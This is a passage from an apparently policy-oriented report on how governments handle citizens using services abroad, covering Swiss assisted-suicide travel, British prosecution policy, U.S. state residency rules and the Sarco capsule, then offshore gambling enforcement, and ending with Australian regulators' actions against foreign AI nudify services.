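Switzerland became a destination for assisted dying through a law that wasn't written for that purpose. Article 115 of its criminal code, in force since 1942, makes it a crime to assist a suicide for selfish motives. Unselfish help is therefore legal, and the article has no residence requirement. According to *Assisted dying from an international perspective and the debate in Germany*, its drafters had in mind isolated acts by individuals, not the organisations that have offered assisted suicide since the 1980s. One of these organisations, EXIT, accepts only Swiss residents, while another, Dignitas, mainly serves foreigners.

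In May 2011, voters in the canton of Zurich, where Dignitas works, rejected a rule that would have required a year's residence in the canton for assisted dying, although the canton was paying about 3,000 Swiss francs to investigate each death. A month later, the federal government decided against changing Article 115.

### Who travelled, and from where

For *Suicide tourism*, Gauthier, Mausbach and colleagues searched the database of Zurich's Institute of Legal Medicine, which examines assisted suicides. They found 611 people who lived abroad and had an assisted suicide in the Zurich area between 2008 and 2012. All but four had gone to Dignitas. The 611 came from 31 countries, mainly Germany (268), Britain (126), France (66) and Italy (44), according to Medical Xpress' *'Suicide tourism' to Switzerland has doubled within four years* (2014). Their median age was 69.

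Neurological diseases, such as multiple sclerosis, were a reason in 47% of cases and cancer in 37%. Earlier Zurich studies had found a higher share of cancer, so Gauthier and colleagues suggest that more people with non-fatal conditions are choosing to die this way. However, the earlier studies included Swiss residents, and many people with terminal cancer may be too ill to travel, which may explain some of the difference.

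The study became known for finding that the number of travellers doubled between 2009 and 2012. Dignitas' *Freitodbegleitungen nach Jahr und Wohnsitz*, a table of deaths by year and country of residence, shows that 2009 was an unusually low starting point.

| Residents of | 2006 | 2009 | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 120 | 35 | 84 | 87 |
| Britain | 26 | 27 | 33 | 24 |
| France | 16 | 7 | 20 | 31 |
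| All countries except Switzerland | 180 | 85 | 185 | 214 |

The number in 2012 was only slightly higher than in 2006. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that bad publicity about four deaths in spring 2008 caused the dip, but the number had already fallen to 132 by 2007. The institute's records are slightly incomplete. Dignitas counted 632 non-residents over the study's five years, 25 more than the researchers found.

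More recent figures are available for only some countries. Dignitas helped 43 people from Britain to die in 2025, according to My Death, My Decision's *New figures show a continued rise in Britons turning to Dignitas*. It helped 37 in 2024 and 40 in 2023, according to *UK Membership of DIGNITAS rises 50% in five years* (2025). The highest number in Dignitas' table is 47, in 2016. These figures exclude Britons who went to other Swiss organisations.

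British membership of Dignitas has grown much faster, by about 69% since 2020, to 2,385. My Death, My Decision, which campaigns for legal assisted dying, presents this as evidence that more people are looking abroad. But in 2025 there were 55 British members for every Briton who died there. Many members may join for reassurance that they could go, or to support the cause. Membership is therefore a poor measure of travel, just as VPN downloads are a poor measure of circumvention.

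Patients also travel to Belgium, so a count based only on Swiss records would be incomplete. Belgian doctors carried out euthanasia for 110 French patients in 2025, according to Parlons Fin de Vie's *Euthanasie, suicide assisté* (2026), a report by the French national centre on end-of-life care.

### Debbie Purdy and the risk to companions

In England and Wales, suicide has been legal since 1961, but assisting one carries up to 14 years in prison. It is therefore legal to travel to Switzerland to die, but a husband who books the flight for his wife may be committing an offence.

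Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether prosecutors would charge her husband if he helped her travel. The House of Lords (2009), then Britain's highest court, considered in her case whether the 1961 act covered help with a death abroad. Lord Hope thought it did, because the offence is the act of helping, which takes place in England. He reasoned that if the location of the death mattered, anyone could avoid the law by taking a vulnerable person across the Scottish border.

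In practice, nobody had been prosecuted. The court heard of 115 journeys made with someone's help. Only eight of these cases had reached the Director of Public Prosecutions, who must approve any charge. He had dropped six for lack of evidence and two because a prosecution was not in the public interest. One of those two concerned the parents of Daniel James, a young man paralysed in a rugby accident. The director published his reasons only in that case.

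This left Purdy unable to judge the risk that her husband would be prosecuted. If it was low, she could wait until she needed his help to travel, but if it was high, she would have to go alone while she still could, and die earlier than she wanted. Others in her position had travelled without their families or given up the idea. The expected penalty, pF in the earlier model, fell on the companion but still influenced the traveller's choice.

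The court ruled that the director had to publish the factors he would consider. It left the offence unchanged because only Parliament could alter it.

### How published discretion replaced the letter of the law

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for prosecutors in respect of cases of encouraging or assisting suicide* (2010) lists 16 factors in favour of prosecution and six against. A charge is less likely if the person who was helped had made a "voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision" and the helper acted wholly out of compassion, gave only minor help, tried to dissuade them or reported the death to the police. It is more likely if the person was under 18 or lacked mental capacity, or if the helper applied pressure, took payment, assisted several strangers or worked for an organisation that provides a place to die.

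The policy tolerates help from a reluctant relative but not an organisation like Dignitas operating in Britain. A law on restricted AI services could similarly distinguish a friend who shares an account from a business that sells access to strangers.

The policy gives no immunity and requires prosecutors to bring a case unless they are sure that the factors against prosecution outweigh those in favour. But the figures in the CPS's *Assisted Suicide* (2026) show that convictions are rare.

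| Cases that police referred, April 2009 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All referrals | 209 |
| CPS did not proceed | 131 |
| Police withdrew the case | 42 |
| Still open | 13 |
| Passed on as possible homicide or another serious crime | 8 |
| Conviction for encouraging or assisting suicide | 6 |
| Acquittal after trial | 2 |

These figures include help with deaths at home, so they don't show how many people who accompanied someone to Switzerland were investigated. But about 540 people from Britain died at Dignitas between 2009 and 2025. Even if every referral had concerned one of these deaths, most of the deaths would not have led to a referral.

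An investigation can itself be a punishment. LBC reported that police investigated Louise Shackleton for almost a year after she accompanied her husband to Dignitas in December 2024. The fear of charges also affects how people prepare. *Travelling to die*, an interview study of Israelis considering an assisted death in Switzerland, found that some hid their plans from their families, partly to protect them from prosecution. This secrecy keeps the plan from the relatives most likely to talk the person out of it or to notice that someone else is pressuring them.

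Opponents of assisted dying object that prosecutors have changed the law without Parliament. In *CPS is failing to prosecute cases of assisted suicide*, the Christian Institute reported critics' claim that Keir Starmer, then director of public prosecutions and later prime minister, was changing the law "by stealth". SPUC, an anti-abortion group that also opposes assisted dying, describes in *Thirteen suspected cases of assisted suicide in England & Wales* a law that remains strict as written but that prosecutors apply unevenly. Supporters of assisted dying also dislike the arrangement. In *Ten assisted suicide cases referred to the CPS last year* (2026), Humanists UK argues that a legal process would be clearer and safer, because the police examine a case only after the person has died.

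The objection about Parliament is weakened by the fact that prosecutors had not charged any known companion before they published the policy, which made an existing practice public. The policy also doesn't seem to have caused a surge in travel. British deaths at Dignitas fell from 27 in 2009 to 26 in 2010 and 22 in 2011, then rose to 33 in 2012. Some people may instead have travelled later in their illness, as Purdy hoped to, but a count of deaths can't show that.

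### Residence rules in the host jurisdiction

Most places that allow assisted dying reserve it for residents. The bill that Parliament considered in 2026 would have required patients to live in England or Wales and be registered with a doctor there, according to *UK End of Life Bill* (Nugent, 2026). A residence rule lets a country change its own law without helping people from neighbouring countries avoid theirs.

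Oregon and Vermont had residency requirements for assisted dying and dropped them after lawsuits. Oregon settled a case in 2022 by agreeing to stop enforcing its requirement, and the legislature repealed it in 2023. Vermont settled with Lynda Bluestein, a Connecticut woman with terminal cancer, and in May 2023 became the first state to remove the requirement from its law, according to Connecticut Public (2023). Americans United for Life (2023), which opposes assisted dying, had warned Vermont's legislators that the change would invite "suicide tourism" and endanger vulnerable people in other states.

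Interest rose in Vermont, where Diana Barnard, a palliative care doctor, could not keep up with calls from would-be patients (Lefrak, 2024). Oregon has better data, which show that prescriptions rose by about 29% in 2023. The Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the end of the state's residence rule.

That explanation doesn't fit well with the state's other figures. Oregon doctors wrote prescriptions for 431 people in 2022, so a 29% rise in 2023 means about 125 more people. Yet only 37 of the 637 people who received one in 2025 came from out of state, according to Daily Tidings' *More Oregonians Are Choosing to End Their Lives*. Out-of-state numbers fell in 2024, though out-of-state deaths fell only slightly, according to The Lund Report's *Oregon Death With Dignity prescriptions grew last year as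 reported deaths declined* (2025). Most of the growth in 2023 therefore probably came from Oregonians.

Deaths are harder to count than prescriptions. Oregon Right to Life's *Oregon Assisted Suicide Prescriptions Increased 8% Last Year* reports 22 out-of-state deaths in 2024. But the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act* (2023) explains that Oregon is unlikely to find out if a non-resident takes the medication home and dies there.

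Removing a residence rule does not remove every legal barrier for patients from other states. Both states allow doctors to prescribe by telemedicine, but according to *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a doctor may face civil or criminal liability if the patient is outside the state at any stage. It is unclear whether a doctor could also be liable if a patient returns to a state that bans assisted dying and takes the medication there. Many patients must therefore either travel while ill or expose their doctor to legal risk.

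A residence rule is a stronger control than a geoblock, because a clinic can ask for a lease or a driving licence. But home jurisdictions can't make the host jurisdiction adopt one.

### Did travel change the law at home?

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether travel leads other countries to amend their laws, and concluded that the British and German cases confirmed that it does. In Britain, Purdy's planned journey led directly to the 2010 policy, which relaxed the country's practice. Germany responded in 2012 with a draft law to punish commercial organisations that assisted suicides. Travel may therefore put assisted dying on the political agenda without determining how governments respond.

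The current state of the law also fits the theory poorly. Only Germany had sent more people to Dignitas by the end of 2018 than Britain's 415, but reform has failed there repeatedly:

- In England and Wales, the House of Commons passed a bill for terminally ill adults in 2025. It ran out of time in the House of Lords after a group of peers proposed hundreds of amendments, as Macdonald (2026), in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, reported. On 11 September 2026, the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, according to Ruffino (2026), in *UK lawmakers reject assisted dying bill for England and Wales*.
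- Scotland's parliament rejected a bill in March 2026.
- The Isle of Man and Jersey, which make their own laws, passed bills in 2025 and 2026.

Spain, by contrast, legalised euthanasia in 2021, although only 32 of its residents had died at Dignitas by the end of 2018. France, the third-largest source of travellers, fits the theory better. Its National Assembly adopted a right to assisted dying on 15 July 2026, and the law then awaited the president's signature.

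British campaigners use these journeys in their arguments. Dave Sowry, who accompanied his wife to Dignitas in 2022, is now co-chair of My Death, My Decision and calls it "horribly unfair" that dying people must look abroad. Companions can come home and campaign, so travel can add to the pressure for reform, which is the opposite of Cohen's safety valve. Charles Foster, an Oxford academic, accepted in 2014 that travel had made the public more familiar with assisted suicide, and uneasy about getting another country to do its "dirty work". He denied that either was a reason to change English law. In the same debate, Alison Twycross, who edited a nursing journal, asked whether improving palliative care might be a better answer than a new law.

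The September vote has not ended the argument. Mullock (2026) writes in *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt* that the debate is far from over. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026) argues that the subject deserves more than a private member's bill, one proposed by an individual legislator.

The effect of reform on travel is clearer. Germany banned organised assistance in 2015, but its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in February 2020. German deaths at Dignitas fell from 87 in 2018, before the ruling, to five in the latest year that Prospect's *A good death* covers. Three associations arranged 1,287 assisted deaths inside Germany in 2025, up from 872 in 2023, according to DGHS (2026), the largest of the three.

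As with Irish abortions, far fewer people had travelled abroad for the service than used it once it was available at home. Supporters can say that the need to travel had suppressed demand, and opponents can say that legal access created it, since the German figures are consistent with both.

### The Sarco capsule and automated assessment

AI has entered this field mainly through a proposal to have software judge mental capacity, the ability to understand and make the decision. Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor and campaigner, designed a capsule called Sarco so that people could die without a doctor's help. Swiss organisations normally depend on a doctor's prescription, which the doctor can refuse to write. Nitschke wanted to remove psychiatric review as well, and in 2021 he described plans to replace it with an AI screening test.

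On 23 September 2024, a 64-year-old American woman became the first person to die in a Sarco capsule, in the Swiss canton of Schaffhausen. Nitschke has said that the AI component was unfinished at the time and that a psychiatrist assessed her in the usual way. In 2025, he said that the software was ready for a new version of the capsule.

On the day of the death, the Swiss interior minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, told parliament that the capsule did not comply with product-safety law. Police detained several people, and prosecutors opened an investigation into whether anyone had unlawfully incited or assisted a suicide. Florian Willet, who led the group that arranged the death, spent about ten weeks in custody before his release. The case did not test whether software may assess capacity, because no software had assessed it.

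Even an accurate test of capacity would be only part of an assessment. British prosecutors' policy is to treat capacity, a settled decision and freedom from pressure as separate matters. A person can fully understand a decision and still be making it because a relative wants them to. To detect that pressure, an assessor may need to speak to other people and return on another day.

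## Market estimates and enforcement records: offshore gambling

Since the mid-1990s, companies in places such as Antigua, Malta and Curaçao have offered online gambling to people whose own governments forbid it. Those governments have blocked payments and websites, licensed domestic competitors, fined the companies and let players sue for their losses. No other remote service has such a long enforcement record, although much of it consists of regulators' own counts and market estimates.

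### Payment blocking

In October 2006, the United States enacted the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which bars gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets and requires payment firms to try to stop such payments. The act does not punish gamblers. Card networks give each merchant a code for its line of business, and a bank can refuse payments that carry the gambling code. Cheques and bank transfers have no such code, so regulators placed most of the duty to stop those payments on banks that had gambling businesses as customers.

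Companies split over how to respond. PartyGaming, a large online poker company listed in London, lost 58% of its market value in one day and closed its site to Americans. The privately owned PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed, arguing that the law did not cover poker because it was a game of skill. They took over much of the American market, and for more than four years, Americans who could no longer play on PartyGaming's site could join one of theirs.

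On 15 April 2011, federal prosecutors charged 11 people, including founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, and seized the sites' web addresses. The prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised players' payments as purchases of jewellery or golf balls from fake online shops, and had persuaded a few small, struggling banks to process them. The payment rules alone had not stopped PokerStars and Full Tilt from offering Americans real-money games, but both sites stopped within days of the criminal charges.

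PokerStars soon refunded its American players, but Full Tilt could not. Prosecutors later alleged that Full Tilt had owed players worldwide about $390 million when it had about $60 million in the bank. For players who had moved to Full Tilt from PartyGaming, the relative harm, k, was probably well above 1, at least for the safety of their deposits.

This is before-and-after evidence with no control group. The law took effect nationwide at once, so researchers can't compare states the way Brown and colleagues did for adult sites.

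The effect of Norway's payment ban is also hard to isolate. Since June 2010, Norwegian banks have had to refuse payments to and from unlicensed gambling companies. Players could still pay through foreign electronic wallets and intermediary firms, so the regulator later ordered banks to refuse payments to named intermediaries. But Norway had removed slot machines from shops and bars in 2007, and its state gambling company opened an online casino in 2014. Any change in foreign gambling over those years could have come from the payment ban, the loss of the machines or the new lawful casino.

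Cryptocurrency weakens payment blocking because players can pay a casino without going through a bank. SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026) reports that Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the Dutch gambling regulator, named cryptocurrency as one cause of growth in illegal gambling. But most people still have to buy cryptocurrency with ordinary money, so the exchanges that sell it can act as gatekeepers. Many unlicensed sites don't depend on cryptocurrency. Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden* reports that the Swedish betting company ATG examined the 20 most visited unlicensed sites in Sweden and found that eight offered direct transactions with Swedish banks.

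### Website blocking in Australia

Australia bans online casinos but licenses online sports betting. Its communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), asks internet providers to block illegal sites under a general power in the Telecommunications Act 1997 (Winston 2026, *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites*).

| Date | Sites blocked since November 2019 | Services that left since 2017 |
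|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 481 | Over 160 |
| November 2025 | 1,369 | Around 220 |
| March 2026 | 1,564 | Over 225 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 1,700 | Over 230 |

The first row comes from ACMA (2022), the next two from ACMA's *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked* (2025) and its 2026 notice of the same name, and the last from Focus Gaming News' *Australia blocks six more illegal gambling sites*.

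About 70% of the departures had happened by May 2022. Between then and March 2026, the ACMA blocked 1,083 more sites, but only about 65 more services left. The companies most willing to obey probably left early, which would fit Swire's distinction between elephants and mice. Some left before blocking began, so the threat of penalties under the tougher 2017 rules may explain some of the departures.

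The number of blocked sites is a poor measure of success. A casino that reopens at five new addresses and has each one blocked adds five to the total without losing all its customers. The total also includes affiliate sites, which earn commission by sending players to casinos. About 16 sites a month were blocked up to May 2022, and almost 50 a month between November 2025 and March 2026. It is impossible to tell from the count whether the ACMA has become faster or there are more addresses to block.

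According to an index from Blask, which sells data on gambling markets, offshore sites' share of Australian gambling demand rose through 2023 and 2024 and peaked at almost 69% in April 2025, more than five years after blocking began. Offshore demand then fell to its lowest level since 2022. The fall came as the ACMA blocked sites faster, so persistent blocking may have worked where slower blocking had not. But the index doesn't measure money, and without an unblocked comparison group, the timing could be a coincidence.

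Blocking may most help people who don't know that a site is illegal. The sites blocked in November 2025 included imitations of two licensed betting companies, and blocking them prevents customers from mistaking them for the licensed companies' sites. Blocking does much less to stop people looking for an offshore casino because no lawful one exists.

### How to calculate channelisation

Many European countries have tried to give gamblers a lawful alternative by licensing online gambling companies and requiring them to protect players. They measure success by channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed companies. In the earlier model, licensing raises A, the value of the best lawful alternative.

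Suppose a country has 100 online gamblers. Ninety use only licensed sites and lose €100 a month each, and ten use only unlicensed sites and lose €900 a month each. Channelisation by players is 90%. But licensed and unlicensed sites each take €9,000 a month, so channelisation by spending (stakes minus winnings) is 50%.

The Dutch figures look much like this example. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), a report by the Dutch gambling regulator, gives these estimates for an average month in the second half of 2025:

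- 480,000 people played only on licensed sites.
- 20,000 played on both kinds of site.
- 30,000 played only on unlicensed sites.

Channelisation by players was therefore 91% or 95%, depending on how one counts people who used both licensed and unlicensed sites. By spending it was 53%. Licensed companies took about €100 million a month, so unlicensed ones must have taken about €89 million. That is roughly €200 for each person using licensed sites and €1,780 for each person using unlicensed ones, about nine times as much.

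This ratio is not k, because people who lose a lot may choose unlicensed sites when licensed sites limit them, and those people would have lost heavily anywhere. The ratio is also unreliable because the player counts come from software on the devices of about 6,000 people, of whom only 300 gamble online. If 30,000 people out of 530,000 use only unlicensed sites, that corresponds to about 17 panel members.

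Counting players shows how many people have the protections of a licensed site, while spending shows where the heaviest gambling happens. Since serious harm is concentrated among people who lose a lot, a regulator that reported only the 95% would give a misleading impression of success. A government could make the same mistake by counting only the users of licensed AI companions if the few people who talk to a chatbot all day use unlicensed ones.

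### How much the estimates depend on the method

Unlicensed casinos don't publish accounts, so the Dutch regulator estimates their revenue from how often people search for them on Google. Its estimates for 2025 have changed repeatedly.

| Published | Period | Licensed share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | First half of 2025 | 49% |
| April 2026 | First half of 2025 | 56% |
| April 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 53% |
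| October 2026 | All of 2025 | 59% |

Before the April report, the regulator noticed that searches for three unlicensed providers had risen and fallen sharply for no apparent reason. It suspected the providers of manipulating their search figures and removed all three from the calculation.

Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. In April the regulator described a slow decline in channelisation and steady growth in illegal revenue. But *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports that the October figure of 59% was up from 54% in 2024. Licensed revenue fell by 18.5% in 2025 (Kansspelautoriteit, *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025*, 2026). Taken at face value, these figures imply that unlicensed revenue fell by a third, from about €1.26 billion to €840 million. In a letter accompanying the October report, the government nevertheless described the overall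 picture as unchanged (1848.nl, *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland*, 2026).

Sweden's official figure is more stable but also combines conflicting estimates. The regulator, Spelinspektionen, put channelisation at 84% in 2025. According to SBC News' *Sweden’s channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives* (2026), this is the average of 89% from a survey of players and 78% from an estimate based on web traffic. For online casinos alone, the survey gave 81% and the traffic estimate 68%, but for sports betting the traffic estimate was higher, at 95% compared with 89%. Neither method is clearly better, because people may not know whether a site has a licence and traffic analysis can miss gambling in apps.

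The figure was 86% for 2023 and 85% for 2024. These falls of one point a year are much smaller than the gap between the methods. The regulator also changed its sources between those two years. SoloAzar's *Gambling Authority's Latest Report Highlights Ongoing Channelization Issues in Sweden* (2025) notes that the regulator stopped using data from H2 Gambling Capital, a commercial firm. The 2024 estimate instead used a survey of 5,767 gamblers and traffic to 2,032 unlicensed sites, according to Focus Gaming News' *Online casino drags down Swedish gambling channelling rate*.

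The traffic estimate also depends on what counts as gambling. "Skin betting", in which people stake decorative items from video games, made up 35% of visits to unlicensed sites in 2025. The Swedish regulator leaves it out because many of these sites also carry news or let people trade items. Including it would raise the number of unlicensed visits by about half. If each skin-betting visit brought in as much money as a visit to an unlicensed casino, the estimate would fall from 78% to about 70%.

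When Sweden opened its gambling market in 2019, less than half of play was on licensed sites, according to AlienWP's *Sweden gambling channelization rate falls* (2026). Foreign companies that already had Swedish customers could then apply for licences. This accounted for part of the early rise in channelisation, the share of play on licensed sites, and it didn't require anyone to change casino. Those customers still benefited, because their casino now had to follow Swedish rules.

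### Who pays for the estimates

Licensed companies benefit from high estimates of the illegal market because these support their case for lower taxes and looser rules. SBC News' *BOS study signals clear channelisation liabilities of Swedish Gambling* (2025) reports that BOS, Sweden's online gambling trade association, compared the country with Denmark and argued that Swedish restrictions were driving casino players away. Denmark opened its market in 2012, and estimates usually put its channelisation at around 90%.

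PwC estimated in 2021 that people in Great Britain were staking £2.8 billion a year on unlicensed sites, double its earlier figure. The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents licensed companies, paid for the research. The head of the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, thought such reports exaggerated the threat.

The choice of unit can also make a market sound larger. Estimates of Sweden's illegal market range from SEK 3.6 billion to 7.3 billion in players' losses, or from SEK 60 billion to 120 billion in stakes. The stakes figures describe the same gambling but are more than 16 times as large because people stake their winnings again. Regulators also have an interest in the estimates, since a high channelisation rate suggests that their work is succeeding. Estimates are safest to compare when they use the same unit and method, whoever paid for them.

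### Higher taxes and tighter limits

Licensed companies often warn that taxes and restrictions will send their customers offshore. The Netherlands increased both within a few months. In October 2024, it capped net deposits at €300 a month for players aged 18 to 23 and €700 for older players, unless they could show they could afford more. It raised the gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later.

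The government expected the tax rise to bring in an extra €108 million in 2025, but it brought in about €2 million, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), a joint report with the finance ministry. This shortfall does not show that the tax drove players away, because online revenue dropped sharply when the deposit limits began, three months before the first tax rise, and then stayed fairly stable. Channelisation had also begun to fall before the tax went up. The regulator and the ministry concluded that they could not separate the effect of the tax from that of the limits.

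The limits reduced losses on licensed sites. The average player there lost €160 a month in the first half of 2024 and €124 in the second half of 2025, and extreme losses became rarer. But the cap applies to each account, so a player with three accounts can deposit €2,100 a month without proving anything. The average number of licensed companies that a player used rose from 2.8 to 3.2 in a year, and the regulator suspects that some players were avoiding the cap by spreading their deposits across licensed sites.

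Players lost about €270 million less on licensed sites in 2025 than in 2024. If a third of that amount moved to unlicensed sites and players stopped losing the rest, the harm test gives a rough break-even value of 3 for k, so the new rules would have increased harm only if each euro lost offshore was more than three times as harmful as a euro lost on a licensed site. If the October estimates are right and unlicensed revenue also fell, there may have been no net movement offshore to offset the gain. However, Groothuizen himself has suggested that the limits may have helped the illegal market grow.

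Average figures can miss the people whom a protection affects most. Swedes can use a national register, Spelpaus, to exclude themselves from all licensed gambling. SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025) describes a survey in which 23% of those who used unlicensed sites gave this exclusion as a reason. These people had recognised that they needed to stop, but sites that ignored the register were still open to them. Their k is probably high. The register could still be worthwhile if many more people on it stopped gambling, but a survey of people who use unlicensed sites can't measure that.

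### Fines, suppliers and advertisers

Fines have worked badly against companies with no assets in the country, as they have for Ofcom. In October 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a record €37 million fine on EOD Code SRL, which says it is registered in Costa Rica, for running a dozen unlicensed casinos. Its inspectors had been able to register and gamble from the Netherlands without obstacle (Gore-Langton 2026, *Gambling regulator hits illegal casino with record €37m fine*). Groothuizen has admitted that such fines are hardly ever collected (Tupikova 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*). He has also called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator can defeat a cross-border black market (Tupikova 2026, *KSA Chairman*).

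The regulator is therefore putting more pressure on gatekeepers. The Kansspelautoriteit (2026) says it worked with the .nl domain registry to make several affiliate sites unreachable, and that social media companies now quickly remove illegal gambling content that it reports. It also plans to focus more on the companies that supply games to illegal casinos.

Suppliers may be the most promising target for enforcement. In ATG's study, 14 of the 20 most visited unlicensed sites used the same platform suppliers as licensed companies. By contrast, only five of the 20 were on the Swedish regulator's blacklist, and those five were still among the most visited. A regulator can make a supplier choose between its lawful and unlawful customers, but only if the supplier earns enough from the lawful market to want to keep it. This gives regulators another reason to license some companies instead of banning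 all of them. An AI companion app that runs on a large developer's model is similarly vulnerable to pressure on its supplier.

Swedish law also leaves some unlicensed online gambling legal, as Spelinspektionen's *The SGA’s situation report* (2025) acknowledges. The rules have applied to sites that target Sweden, for example by using its language or currency, so an English-language site that takes euros could accept Swedes without breaking the law.

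### Players who sue, and Malta's shield

Foreign courts enforce compensation more readily than fines, and players in Germany and Austria have used this difference to sue Maltese gambling companies for their losses. They argue that the companies had no licence in the players' countries, so the contracts were void and the companies must return the money.

The Court of Justice of the European Union supported the main part of this argument on 16 April 2026 (*Online games of chance*, 2026). A player in Germany had lost money between 2019 and 2021 on online slot machines and bets on lottery results, which German law then prohibited. The two operators had Maltese licences. The player transferred the claim to a third company, which sued in Malta, and the Maltese court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law protected the operators.

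The EU's Court of Justice ruled that member countries may restrict each other's gambling services to protect consumers and don't have to accept another member's gambling licence. It cited the risks of online gambling, including constant access, isolation and the absence of limits on how often people play. Germany began licensing such games in July 2021, but this did not excuse companies that had offered them earlier. EU law therefore allows national courts to treat the contracts as void and order the companies to repay players' losses. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU rules online gambling licences carry no cross border protection* warns operators that they face such claims for any period in which they lacked a local licence.

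In January 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Wunner* on which country's law governs tort (civil wrong) claims over online gambling (Cassar, 2026, *CJEU Clarifies Applicable Law For Online Gambling Torts*). The choice of law can decide such a case, because a game may be lawful where the company is based but unlawful where the player lives.

Malta has tried to protect its gambling industry with a shield law like those protecting American abortion providers. A 2023 amendment known as Bill 55 added Article 56A to its Gaming Act. The article lets Maltese courts refuse to enforce foreign judgments against licensed gambling companies, according to Focus Gaming News' *ECJ reinforces Germany’s stance against Maltese gambling operators*. A player who wins a judgment in Vienna may therefore be unable to collect it in Malta, where the company keeps its money.

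EU members normally have to enforce each other's civil judgments, with a narrow exception for judgments that clearly violate their own public policy. In 2025, the European Commission began proceedings against Malta over Article 56A. The April ruling makes Malta's public-policy argument harder, since Malta can no longer maintain that the German ban violated EU law. The ruling did not strike down the article, because the Court was answering questions about German law. iGamingCapital.mt reports that Article 56A remains in force and may soon face a definitive test.

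Claims by players have an advantage over fines because thousands of people have a reason to bring them, and companies can buy the claims and pursue them in bulk. But the prospect of recovering losses can also encourage the gambling that the law forbids. Suppose a player bets €100 at even odds with a 48% chance of winning. The expected loss is €4. If the player can keep any winnings and has more than about an 8% chance of reclaiming a loss, the bet is profitable on average, ignoring legal costs. The Court did not regard playing on a site licensed elsewhere as enough to show an abuse of rights, and left questions of bad faith to national law. A court could refuse claims from people who gambled in order to sue, but it would have to determine their intent.

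### Antigua against the United States

A host jurisdiction can also challenge the restriction itself. In 2003, Antigua and Barbuda complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American laws against online gambling violated a US commitment to open its market for recreational services. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling in that commitment.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the promise covered gambling. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, which the treaty allows. But it found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to foreign and domestic companies, because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A government may therefore ban a service on moral grounds, but it weakens its case if it lets domestic companies sell the same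 service.

The United States did not change its laws to comply. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in December 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. They reasoned that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, so Antigua had lost only that part of the market. Import duties on American goods would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. The WTO gave final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua threatened to sell American films and music without paying the owners, but did not do so.

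The United States withdrew its promise on gambling and offered other trading partners, including the EU, better access to markets such as warehousing as compensation. By Antigua's account, employment in its gambling industry had fallen from more than 4,000 to fewer than 500. Antigua won the legal argument but gained almost nothing, mainly because it could not hurt a much larger economy. A complaint by the EU or China over a restricted AI service would carry more weight. A country would be most exposed to such a complaint if it licensed AI therapists from domestic companies but refused equivalent foreign ones.

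### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Of the tools used against offshore gambling, payment blocking is the least likely to work as well against AI services. Gamblers need to deposit money and collect winnings, so blocking either makes a site less attractive, but chatbot users have no winnings to collect. Many chatbots are free, and others cost so little that a user can buy access through a friend or a reseller. Payment firms could still cut off a companion app that depends on subscriptions, or a nudify site that charges for each image.

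The difference in revenue per user also affects how persistently a provider will try to get around blocks. If an unlicensed casino earns close to €1,780 a month from each Dutch player, it can afford to keep opening new web addresses indefinitely. A company that earns $10 a month from each user of a companion chatbot has much less reason to do so and might give up after a few blocks. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who share models for free.

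Gambling is also easier to study because the losses are financial. Regulators can add them up, however imperfectly, and players can sue to recover them. Someone whose chatbot gave dangerous advice may have lost no money beyond the subscription fee, so a refund would neither compensate them nor deter the company. A personal injury claim could be worth much more, but the person would have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, whereas a gambler needs little more than a bank statement and proof that the company had no licence.

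## Regulators' case records: foreign chatbots, companions and image generators

Several regulators have ordered foreign AI companies to check users' ages, change their products or stop serving the country. Unlike traffic data, the regulators' case records show how each company responded. But the regulators write these records themselves, and the records often end once a company has responded, so they rarely show what users did next. The fullest set comes from Australia's eSafety, which has concentrated on nudify services.

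### Nudify services in Australia

In September 2025, eSafety sent a formal warning to a UK-based company whose nudify services had featured in cases involving sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. According to eSafety, the company had advertised "schoolgirl" images and the ability to undress "any girl". Its three services received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. In November, the company blocked Australians from using them. The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

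New industry codes took effect on 9 March 2026. They require AI services that can generate sexual material to keep out users under 18. eSafety soon wrote to a nudify provider in Argentina and received no reply. eSafety (2026) reports that the service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits that month. In May, the regulator formally directed the company to introduce age checks within 14 days.

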